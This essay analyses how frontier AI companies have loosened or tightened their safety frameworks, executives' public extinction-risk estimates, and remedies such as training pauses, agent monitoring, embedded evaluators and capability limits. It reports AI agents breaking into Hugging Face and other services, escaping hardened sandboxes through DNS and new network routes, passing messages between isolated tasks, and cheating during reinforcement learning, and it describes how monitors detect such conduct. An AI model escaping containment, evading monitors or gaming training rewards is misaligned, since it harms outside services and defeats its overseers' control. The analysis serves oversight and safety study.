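The table below counts the main changes the three companies have announced. Some changes could go in either column, and I have left out edits that only clarify the wording.

| | Looser | Tighter |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | 3: persuasion dropped; nuclear and self-replication risks moved to a lower tier; rival provision | 2: reports on safeguards; new research categories for models that underperform on purpose or undermine safeguards |
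| Anthropic, 2024–2026 | 9: the six above; self-replication limit downgraded to a checkpoint; a security promise for weaker models dropped; fewer staff see full risk reports | 8: new thresholds for AI research and for weapons; reports on capabilities and safeguards; more outside advice; regular risk reports; public safety goals; outside review at its trust's request; disclosure of redactions |
| Google DeepMind, 2025–2026 | 0 | 6: the additions above |

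In total, the revisions include 12 loosenings and 16 tightenings, so the frameworks haven't only become weaker. But this count gives a longer testing interval the same weight as the loss of a promise to stop. Of the 16 tightenings, seven require more reporting or review, seven add a danger to watch for or an earlier warning, and two raise the standard of protection against theft. The loosenings mostly concern what the company must test, what it must protect against and when it must hold back. Publishing a report costs a company less than delaying a model, so one would expect a cost gradient to produce this pattern.

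There is also good evidence that the early limits were badly drawn. Anthropic's written sixfold buffer was meant to ensure that tests flagged a model while it was still well short of the dangerous level. Anthropic later admitted that its tests in one area had never been designed to establish that distance. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, calls the High threshold for hacking vague and the Critical one extremely high, and the July dispute supported this criticism. Anthropic writes that its threshold for AI research "has proven difficult to operationalize".

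Bad drafting explains why a limit had to change better than it explains why the change loosened it. An engineer who doesn't know how strong a bridge is usually adds steel. Anthropic could have demanded a larger buffer when it found that it couldn't measure the existing one, and hired more testers when testing every three months proved rushed, but it chose flexibility both times. Those decisions may have been good, since a rushed test is worth little, but they also cost less. Cost and workload pressure can probably loosen a vague limit more easily, because nobody can show that the new version is less safe.

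The dates of the revisions don't help much in choosing between the two readings. Barkett and colleagues suggested checking whether revisions follow safety findings or competitive events, but these companies release models so often that almost any revision comes within weeks of a rival's launch. The companies' stated reasons are better evidence, and Anthropic gave competition as its reason for the largest loosening.

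### Revisions that leave a record

An announced revision has a date, a text and people who approved it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose each change, and the board approves it after consulting the company's trust. The February 2026 rewrite counts as a choice under the four checks for telling drift from choice. The revisions resemble changes to Cook and Rasmussen's marginal boundary, which an organization sets for itself and can move, more than the movement Rasmussen described, which no one recorded because no one noticed it. OpenAI's stricter controls after the Hugging Face attack also fit Cook and Rasmussen's observation that the marginal boundary moves inward in one step after a painful accident.

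A company's practice can still change while its written limits stay the same. OpenAI's framework did not change between February and July 2026, but the disputes were about how the company applied it.

Anthropic has published a rare example of this kind of movement. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under the policy and found four lapses, which it considered to pose minimal risk. One round of tests was three days late. Staff had replaced some of the specified test tasks. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and one set couldn't establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic began tracking the missing techniques and changed or clarified the policy in response to the other three lapses. It set the testing interval at six months, clarified the wording on test tasks, and replaced the buffer with informal estimates. Amalberti described hospitals where staff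 stopped seeing a routine violation as a violation. Anthropic's lapses were small and it reported them itself, but in three of the four cases it moved the written rule toward what staff were already doing.

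## AI leaders who state the risk openly

The executives who approve these written limits have also said publicly that AI might kill very large numbers of people. This fits poorly with the migration theory, which explains how an organization can get into danger that nobody chose. The ferry managers at Zeebrugge may have believed that crews always shut the bow doors, but someone who puts the chance of disaster at one in four and then trains a stronger model is knowingly accepting the danger.

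### Who said what

In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI (Geudens, 2026, *What will actually cause AI to 'kill all humans'*). The signers included the heads of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Anthropic (Dario Amodei) and Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis). The statement, quoted in full in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), calls reducing that risk a "global priority" on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no probability or date and includes no request to stop building AI. A person could sign it while thinking extinction very unlikely, much as people support preparing for a pandemic they don't expect this year.

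The statements in the table are more specific. Altman's 2015 remark comes from Newell Street's *On AI Doom*, and Hassabis's appeal comes from TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'*. The rest of the table comes from three 2026 Axios pieces, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* and *Sam Altman's sobering siren*, and from Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026).

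| Date | Speaker | What might happen | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Altman | The end of the world, with "great companies" in the meantime | "Probably" |
| 2025 | Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |
| By September 2026 | Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI | Human extinction | Up to 20% |
| July 2026 | Hassabis | He wants "urgent action" before AI matches people in general | None given |
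| 2 September 2026 | Altman | "We are just sailing in unknown waters" | None given |
| 6 September 2026 | Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist | No company can responsibly keep going at full speed "for much longer" | None given |
| September 2026 | Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic | AI kills all humans within ten years | Over 10% |
| September 2026 | Jason Wolfe, OpenAI researcher | Several ways for AI to "go poorly for humanity" | Doesn't know, for extinction |
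| September 2026 | Paul Christiano, new member of OpenAI's board | People permanently lose control, and most could die | Expects the loss of control, if companies build superintelligence without better alignment |

(Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend, and superintelligence means AI far more capable than people.)

These figures can't be averaged, because they refer to different events. Hubinger's covers only extinction within ten years. Amodei's "really, really badly" could include disasters that most people survive, and it has no time limit. Christiano's expectation depends on a condition OpenAI could still avoid meeting. Altman's 2015 remark sounds at least half joking.

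Nearly all of these statements are also personal opinions. Hubinger wrote "I personally think", and Anna Wang, an Anthropic researcher who said there was no viable scientific plan for the risks of self-improving AI, added that she was writing in a personal capacity. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that even Amodei's September essay on slowing down was personal. The companies speak more cautiously. Anthropic's prospectus lists human extinction among its risk factors but gives no probability. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) quotes the company's promise to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". No company appears to have adopted any of the figures as its own.

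Most of the September remarks were replies to Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon's criticism was that the safety work was too weak for the pressure on it, not that it was fake. Coxon thought that researchers who saw the hazards clearly kept going because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) notes that he had joined Anthropic only that July and didn't work on safety. But two Anthropic researchers called his account "broadly accurate", and Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

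Coxon also wrote that executives choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press and express more fear in private. Sceptics suspect instead that companies exaggerate the danger to make their products look powerful. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, replied that he would give up all his shares for a 1% better chance of surviving. Outsiders can't check either claim. Amodei told CBS News that the industry had lied about the risks for too long, so its openness has been inconsistent at best (*"For too long the industry lied" about AI risks*, 2026).

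By November, many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed that their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Some wanted to stop training new ones. Several said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared that executives would put profit first. Mills had more than two dozen sources, but they were anonymous and some may not work at either company. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had already delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security.

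### The argument for building it anyway

Amodei gives the fullest justification in Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. Set out as premises, it goes roughly like this:

1. Many companies and countries can build powerful AI, so some of them will.
2. How dangerous it is depends on how people build it, and a careful company can make the whole field safer.
3. The benefits are enormous, especially in medicine.
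4. Stopping is neither feasible nor desirable.

So a careful company should build it. Each premise has some support, and each has a weak point.

The case for the first premise, that others will build it anyway, rests mainly on China. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". The premise looks weaker among American companies. Within days of Amodei's September essay, Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Altman told his staff that OpenAI was considering slowing down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two racing firms, racing and holding back can each be stable, depending on what each firm expects of the other, so the premise may be true partly because everyone believes it.

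*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time well. If that is right, it makes a big difference whether a rival would build the same system now or two years later, and the claim that a rival would build it "anyway" leaves out that difference.

Amodei supports the second premise with what he calls a "race to the top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always take an interest in the practice. There is also outside evidence, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published safety frameworks within eight months of Anthropic's. But Anthropic later gave careless rivals as its reason for dropping its promise to pause, so competitors influence Anthropic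 too.

Amodei concedes that a company in the lead "also accelerates the field". A careful company therefore lowers the total risk only if its good influence outweighs the competition it adds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 20% without the careful company. Its example and safety research cut that by 30%, to 14%, but the extra competition raises the result by a quarter, to 17.5%, which is slightly lower than without the company. Over some years, cost and workload pressure could make the company less careful, until its good influence cuts the risk by only 10%. With the same extra competition, the risk would then be 22.5%, higher than without the company.

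| | Good influence | Effect of extra competition | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company absent | none | none | 20% |
| Company present, early years | 30% cut | 25% rise | 17.5% |
| Company present, after migration | 10% cut | 25% rise | 22.5% |

Nobody in this example decides to cross from the second row to the third. The migration theory is therefore both a rival explanation of the companies' behaviour and an objection to Amodei's argument. His argument depends on a builder that stays careful, and Rasmussen gives reasons to expect that the builder won't, unless a lasting counter-gradient offsets the pressure of cost and workload.

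Few critics deny that the benefits of AI could be large. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The disagreement is about how much harm a delay would do. About 60 million people die each year, so even if AI ended all death on the day it arrived, a one-year delay would lose about 60 million lives. Lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save about 80 million lives on average, counting only people alive today. Under these very generous assumptions about the benefits, a one-year delay would save more lives than it loses if it lowered the risk by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point.

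People who disagree about the chance of extinction will therefore disagree about the delay. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, puts the chance of complete extinction so low that it isn't worth discussing, though it takes attacks on infrastructure and biological risks seriously. On that view, a delay does far more harm than good unless it prevents smaller disasters. Bensinger and colleagues, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think extinction is the expected result of building superintelligence with anything like present methods, in which case the benefits would never arrive.

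The fourth premise doesn't distinguish between a company stopping its own work and making others stop. Anthropic could stop tomorrow, but it couldn't make anyone else stop. Coxon suggested a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, and Bensinger and colleagues also want governments to act, so neither is asking one company to solve the problem alone. Alex Bores, a New York legislator and critic of the industry, pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits. Audits wouldn't pause development, but a company that resists rules that would also bind its rivals has a weaker claim that competition leaves it no choice. However, Altman and Pachocki called in June for an international body that could slow development, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*.

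Amodei writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Hubinger, who leads the relevant research there, wrote that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to have one. Both statements can be true, but Amodei's condition for stopping doesn't cover the likelier danger, which is that safe AI is possible and Anthropic builds superintelligence before it knows how to align it.

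### A probability is not a limit anyone works to

Defenders of drift models can reply that a risk estimate such as 10% doesn't guide daily work. Anthropic released five models in one product line in eleven months, a rate of about 55 per decade. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over those releases, each would carry a risk of about 1 in 500. An engineer can't use that number to decide whether a test needs a monitor, because it doesn't show how close today's work is to the safety boundary or whether the monitor would help.

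The estimates are also very unstable. Bensinger and colleagues quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, giving 10% over 20 years on one occasion and more than 50% on another, though he worded the danger differently. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh explains that research on the subject faces deep uncertainty because an event that would end the species has either been extremely unlikely in the past or has no precedent. According to Axios, people inside an AI company can use 10% as shorthand for not knowing.

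This reply is partly right, but other industries do turn probabilities into working limits. US nuclear regulators aim for less than one damaged reactor core in 10,000 years of operation, and engineers analyse each plant's pumps and valves against that goal. A 10% risk over a decade is about 1% a year, which is a hundred times as high, for a far worse outcome. The three safety frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do, but none sets a maximum acceptable chance of catastrophe. Perhaps nobody could calculate one. Still, the leaders know that their figure isn't connected to any limit, and they have chosen or at least accepted this.

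### Drift beneath leaders who accept the risk

When leaders openly accept a risk, small decisions lower in the organization can still migrate toward the safety boundary. OpenAI's leaders had warned for years that people might lose control of AI, but in June 2026 its on-call staff let a hacking test continue after an alert, and its monitors weren't running on such tests. No published evidence suggests that anyone compared those choices with a probability of catastrophe. Interconnects describes the AI companies as continually "underwater" in the work they feel they should do, which is workload pressure in Rasmussen's sense.

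AI companies whose leaders state the risk openly could still drift toward the safety boundary, as NASA did. Everyone there knew that spaceflight was dangerous, yet the agency came to accept O-ring damage case by case. Accepting a large risk may make drift easier. Someone who already sees a 10% chance of catastrophe won't notice the extra thousandth of a percentage point from a skipped check, but if several hundred people each add that much, the total risk rises by a few tenths of a point.

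The opposite effect is possible too, because employees who fear extinction have a stronger reason than ferry crews to do their checks. Nobody has measured which effect is larger at these companies.

### Can the warning itself become routine?

Vaughan's theory suggests a further reply: people can get used to saying that their work might kill everyone. Paddo counts two years of resignations by safety researchers with much the same message as Coxon's. Jan Leike's, from OpenAI in 2024, reached 6 million views on X, and one from Anthropic in February 2026 reached about a million. Coxon's reached 169 million within five days. Much of the public was apparently hearing for the first time something that staff discussed routinely. According to Interconnects, life inside the companies, especially Anthropic, makes distorted views seem normal, though these include exaggerated fears as well as misplaced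 confidence.

The phrase "acceptable risk" in NASA's paperwork also shocked outsiders after Challenger, but they had misunderstood it, whereas outsiders correctly understand Hubinger when he says that AI could kill all humans.

One remark in Altman's September interview is closer to what Vaughan found. About seven weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, he said, "It has all gone quite well so far," and better than people had expected. Even without that incident, a quiet period would be poor evidence of safety. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over a decade, any single year would still pass without a catastrophe about 99% of the time. A quiet year is even weaker evidence if the risk lies mostly in later, stronger models, as many of the worried researchers believe.

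Amodei's behaviour fits routine acceptance less well. In 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, he thought slowing down made little sense. He changed his mind in 2026, citing the Hugging Face attack as one of two reasons. He expected that a similar group of agents might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. Paddo complained in September that agreeing with Coxon had "cost nothing and changed nothing", but at the end of November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. A group that had fully normalized a warning sign would probably have treated the attack as somebody else's mistake.

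### A knowing gamble

The other view is that no theory of drift is needed, because the leaders know the danger and have reasons for accepting it. On this view, the right questions are whether those reasons are good and who is accountable for the result. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei's concern is genuine but second to his commercial ambitions, because he wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. Amodei could answer that a careful company needs money to stay near the frontier of AI development. That answer is consistent, but it would justify almost any other step toward growth, so it gives little guidance about when to refuse one.

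The Columbia investigators rejected the comparison with Russian roulette because a player knows death may be imminent. That reasoning is a much weaker defense for the head of an AI company who has put the chance of disaster at one in four. In his appendix to the Challenger commission's report, Feynman wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. Leaders of AI companies have given figures as alarming as their researchers'. So they can't be unaware of the risk in the way the managers Vaughan studied were, unless they don't really believe the figures they give.

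People can gamble knowingly without being cynical. Vaughan's "amoral calculator" weighs the penalty for breaking a rule against the profit, whereas Amodei weighs a danger to everyone against benefits to everyone. His argument could be mistaken without being amoral. In his November essay, he also rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice", because he thinks people can change the odds by what they do.

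He is right that the odds aren't fixed, but this makes the builders more responsible, because they can change the odds. His point also doesn't address consent. Astronauts volunteer, and an airline passenger can refuse to fly, but nobody can opt out of an AI catastrophe. Amodei seems to recognize this problem. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*, reports his view that a few AI leaders, himself included, shouldn't be in charge of the technology's future.

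The gamble can also lead to the drift. Leaders choose to enter the race, set the launch dates and divide the chips, and staff then adapt to those pressures without choosing any particular danger. At Boeing, managers chose to avoid simulator training, and people who each knew only part of the problem later let the MCAS redesign through. But Boeing's managers apparently didn't expect their schedule to weaken the aircraft's safety. Amodei, by contrast, has written that commercial incentives can drive a "race to the bottom" on safety. If a leader expects the pressure to wear down precautions and applies it anyway, calling the result "drift" excuses him much less than it excuses the staff.

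### What evidence would decide

An investigator could study an AI company as Vaughan studied NASA, starting from particular decisions. For example, the investigator could ask who left the monitors off research tests, and what that person knew and expected. A memo that estimated the added danger and approved the saving would be evidence of a deliberate choice. Dozens of sensible-looking exceptions, made by different people who never mentioned catastrophe, would point to migration, even if the chief executive was publicly warning of the risk at the time.

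Public statements concern AI in general, so they can't settle whether drift explains these leaders' decisions. Private records might help. Drift would be a less likely explanation if minutes showed executives using their own estimates of the probability of disaster when they decided on a release, and a more likely one if those estimates appeared only in essays and interviews. However, executives who expect lawsuits have a reason to keep such estimates out of minutes. It would also help to know whether leaders had received specific warnings, like the one that reached the head of Boeing's 737 programme in 2018, and what they did next.

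The argument for building relies on rivals who won't hold back, so a company that believes the argument should slow down if its rivals agree to do so and outsiders can verify it. If the company found a new reason to keep going, that would show that competition wasn't its real reason. Amodei could also make his promise to stop easier to judge by saying now which test results or missing safeguards would persuade him that Anthropic couldn't build the next model safely.

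## What pushes operations back from the boundary

Leaders who knowingly accept a large risk can still try to stop the safety margin from shrinking, and several AI companies began to do so in 2026. Rasmussen's 1997 paper helps judge which of their measures might last, because in it he weighs three general remedies and has doubts about two of them.

### Rasmussen's three remedies

One remedy is to widen the safety margin, for example with better equipment or an extra barrier. Rasmussen expected people to adapt to the wider margin and use it up, as road users had done with anti-lock brakes and separate bicycle paths. The best-known study of the brakes compared Munich taxis with and without them and found about as many accidents in both groups. Some psychologists explain this as people aiming for a constant level of risk. Rasmussen thought drivers respond to how the car handles as it nears loss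 of control, so better brakes let them brake later. If he was right, staff can use up a new safeguard without judging the risk at all.

Safety campaigns push back against cost and workload pressure, but only while the campaigns continue. NASA's safety staff, for example, grew after the Challenger accident and shrank again with the budget. Rasmussen credited this kind of effort with much of the high level of industrial safety in his day, but doubted that it could achieve much more.

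He thought the most promising remedy was to find the safety boundary, show it to the people doing the work, and let them practise coping near it. He cited no trial of this, but airlines have done something similar. Since the 1970s large airliners have carried an alarm that sounds when the aircraft gets too close to the ground, and pilots practise the escape climb in simulators. Crashes in which a crew flew a working aircraft into the ground became much rarer, though better radar and navigation also helped. An AI company has no instrument that measures its distance from disaster the way an airliner measures its height above the ground.

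### What companies have done and what they have promised

By early December 2026, AI companies and the US government had tried or proposed six main measures.

| Measure | Done | Promised or proposed | Effect in Rasmussen's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses in training | OpenAI stopped some training twice | Further pauses "when needed" | Relieves the pressure for a while |
| Monitoring of agents during training and tests | OpenAI requires it for its stronger models | More alignment checks during training | Widens the margin |
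| Outside evaluators inside the company | Six people at Anthropic; OpenAI has signed four organisations | Employee-like access at OpenAI and elsewhere | Helps locate the operating point |
| Agreed limits on capability | OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures on one possible measure | The limits themselves | Would weaken the cost gradient |
| A minimum testing period before internal use | | Proposed | Would weaken the cost gradient |
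| Outside auditors | Six companies have agreed to a deadline | Audits, and the standards for them | Would help locate the operating point |

### Two pauses at OpenAI

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July also broke into four other services, which OpenAI hasn't named, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI then stopped several kinds of work. Most of the dates below come from the company, but those of the September pause come from Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

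| What OpenAI stopped | When | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which models could execute code or use internet-connected tools | Straight after the July attack | Some resumed under tighter controls; others had to change first |
| Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release | Before 18 August | Two weeks |
| Its largest planned training run | Before 18 August | Until 28 August |
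| Work on Astra that fell short of new security rules | Early August | A significant share was still stopped on 18 August |
| Training of its most advanced models | About 20 September | 11 days, until 1 October |

A team normally finishes sooner if it skips a security check, but a pause changes this cost gradient. When OpenAI stopped a project until it met the new rules, meeting them was the team's quickest way back to work. This incentive ends when the work restarts.

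It also doesn't guarantee that anyone finds the boundary. OpenAI had to stop training again about three weeks after restarting its largest run. Experimental models had exploited a flaw in DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, to reach outside services. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* describes agents probing government websites in unexpected ways. It is more likely that the August controls had an undiscovered gap than that staff had become careless in those three weeks.

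OpenAI wrote that the pauses caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. It plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, or just under $1 billion a week, so leaving a tenth of its chips idle for two weeks would waste about $190 million. It could probably use many of those chips for other work, but it couldn't recover the time it lost to competitors.

OpenAI also had unusually strong reasons to accept that cost. The attack was public, and state officials had begun asking questions. For Astra, OpenAI's own safety framework required it to slow down until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI has since promised to keep its safeguards ahead of the risks, "including pacing capabilities when needed". That promise would be harder to keep if only OpenAI's staff knew about a warning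 sign, and outsiders might never learn whether the company had kept it.

Anthropic's pause on the general release of new advanced models began on 30 November, so it is too early to judge. The pause alone doesn't reduce the risk from models that Anthropic's staff already use internally.

### Attacking the fence before the models do

OpenAI's October changes come closest to Rasmussen's preferred remedy. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes offline environments for training and testing. The company then had its strongest models try to break out of them. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes, and pass messages between tasks that should have been isolated. The search was also useful outside the company, since OpenAI disclosed a flaw in widely used software at the same time, according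 to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

This is a real attempt to find a boundary before an accident reveals it. But it covers only the boundary between a contained model and the outside world, and it depends on how good the attackers are. The next model may find a route that the current ones missed, so OpenAI would have to repeat the search for each new model, probably under pressure to start training.

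Stronger containment also widens the safety margin, and OpenAI could use up that margin as the taxi drivers used up the one their brakes gave them. A team that trusts the offline environment may run tests there that it would once have thought too dangerous. That might be sensible, because somebody has to study dangerous models somewhere, but the company would then be less safe than people would expect from the new barriers.

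### Paying for monitors on every run

Monitoring AI agents continuously uses computing power. OpenAI estimates that it takes about 20% of the computing power used by the models it monitors, though this varies a lot. At that rate, a company with a fixed number of chips for its agents would run about 17% fewer agents, and a rival that did no monitoring could do 20% more work with the same chips.

The system has several stages. Small detectors check the model's internal activity for every piece of text it produces and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which cost more to run. OpenAI's rule on monitoring training and tests applies to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for Astra it covers any work with tools.

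If a rule requires monitoring for every run, monitoring grows with the number of runs, unlike a safety team's fixed budget. Someone would have to change the rule to reduce the monitoring.

The detectors could still become less sensitive. Most alerts will probably be false alarms, each alert uses compute, and the most serious ones interrupt people's work. An engineer who raises the threshold slightly saves the company money and spares colleagues interruptions, and on most days nothing bad follows. Rasmussen expected changes like this to last. OpenAI could guard against this by regularly planting fake escapes and publishing the share that the monitors catch.

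### Outside evaluators with desks in the building

In September, Amodei proposed three steps for slowing AI development to a pace that safety work can match.

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance without checks.
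3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

A company can take only the first step alone. Some forms of agreement between companies raise legal difficulties, so Amodei thinks the second step needs government support. The third step has barely begun, although he welcomed White House moves toward a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun work. The team's six members have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

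Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this kind of access matters. Testing a finished model shortly before release couldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on company practices, such as whether monitors cover every use of a model and how staff respond to alerts. An evaluator inside OpenAI in June might have asked why a hacking test was still running after its agents had been caught exchanging messages. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it is becoming an embedded evaluator, but the point about timing seems right.

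METR will publish its results, and *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic can, however, require METR to remove some sensitive details. The company says it can't share everything publicly, and gives compute and training information as examples of what is commercially sensitive. An outsider would need compute figures to see whether safety work is losing its share of the chips. METR could still report that the share had fallen without giving the numbers, if the agreement allows it.

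Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He also thinks METR has too few staff, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors answer to a government.

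These objections are strong against the idea that six people could stop Anthropic from doing something, but weaker against the idea that they could tell the public about it. Anthropic would attract a lot of attention if it expelled them now, but less if it quietly declined to renew the arrangement in a few years or gave the next team fewer permissions. Vaughan's advice to replace outside observers every year would apply here too.

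OpenAI has so far delivered less than it promised. Altman pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic, and on 16 November the company signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo and the interpretability company Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but said the agreements fell short of employee-level access. He also noted that OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its White House accord commitments and didn't mention Altman's pledge. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it may still go further.

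### Does a race to the top change the gradient?

Amodei's "race to the top" is the idea that if a company's good safety practices attract researchers and customers, its rivals have a commercial reason to copy those practices. Part of the cost gradient would then push companies toward safety without any law or agreement, and this could last as long as the competition does.

Embedded evaluators are a fair test. Anthropic made its pledge in September, and Altman matched it within days. Two months later, OpenAI had signed something weaker. The race quickly produced a promise, but making that promise was much easier than giving full access would have been.

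Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is racing on both safety and capability and drawing its rivals into both races. He thinks this is a bad trade because even Anthropic's standards are far too low. Amodei concedes that his approach still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead, which weakens the case for staying ahead.

Mowshowitz also doubts that recruits give other companies reliable information when they say which practice drew them to Anthropic. Some may have praised that practice partly to fit in there, so the other companies could misjudge how much it matters.

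Even an honest recruit can name only practices that outsiders can see, such as a published policy or a team of outside evaluators. Few applicants would know whether a company monitors its research tests. The race to the top should therefore do most to improve visible safeguards, and it would probably have done little about the gap that led to the Hugging Face attack.

### Limits on capability, and what to measure

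On 30 November OpenAI's Altman and Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing a limit, and the limits would then move. Altman and Brockman also said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

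Their colleague Jakub Pachocki suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words, so lower is better. Companies could agree, for example, that nobody goes below 6 without showing certain safeguards. Perplexity is attractive because it reduces each company's model to a single number.

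Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a limit on perplexity would push companies toward more reinforcement learning.

That last objection is serious because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting text. A company that had reached the perplexity limit could keep improving its models this way without crossing it. OpenAI later found that it had rewarded some kinds of cheating during this stage of training, so a limit on perplexity could steer companies toward the methods that most need watching.

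Still, limits that bind every company would let each one hold back without falling far behind, which pauses and monitors can't do. The economic models of racing suggest that this works only if each company can see what the others are doing, so embedded evaluators are probably a precondition. So far the two companies have published measurements but have not agreed on any limit. Amodei has proposed putting speed limits into law, in an outline for legislation that also covers risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and pacing.

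### A minimum testing period before internal use

If the danger begins when a company's own staff start using a model, a minimum testing period should end before internal use, not before public release. If the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice applied to internal use, researchers would work with the older model for four more weeks.

If the new model would have made research 10% faster, a company loses about two working days of progress by going four weeks without it. If it would have made research 50% faster, the company loses two weeks. A company could therefore adopt the rule alone today with little loss if its models add little to its research, but the loss would grow as they add more. Unfortunately, that is also when careful testing before internal use matters most, so the pressure to shorten the period would grow along with the need for it.

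A fixed testing period would remove some of the reward for hurrying, because a team that finished its tests in three days would still have to wait. It wouldn't ensure that anyone uses the remaining days well. It is also hard to say when internal use starts, because a model already runs code and uses tools during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, so containment and monitoring have to be in place before the testing period begins.

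### The White House deadlines

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord in September. On 3 December the White House announced deadlines for it, saying the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

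The main advantage of the accord is that no signatory has to bear the cost alone. Regular audits could also hold up better than a pause once public attention fades, because someone has to write the next report whether or not there has been an incident. But the accord is voluntary, so this depends on the companies and the administration staying interested.

The order of the deadlines is odd, since the companies will choose their auditors a month before they know what standards the auditors should apply. A company could pick a firm that is good at checking paperwork and then find that the job requires people who can tell whether a monitor works.

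Auditors' independence also depends on who chooses and pays them. An AI auditor with only six large potential clients could become as dependent on them as the ship certifiers in Rasmussen's map were on shipowners. If the government assigned the auditors, or the companies paid for audits through a common fund, an auditor would be less likely to lose its next contract over a harsh report.
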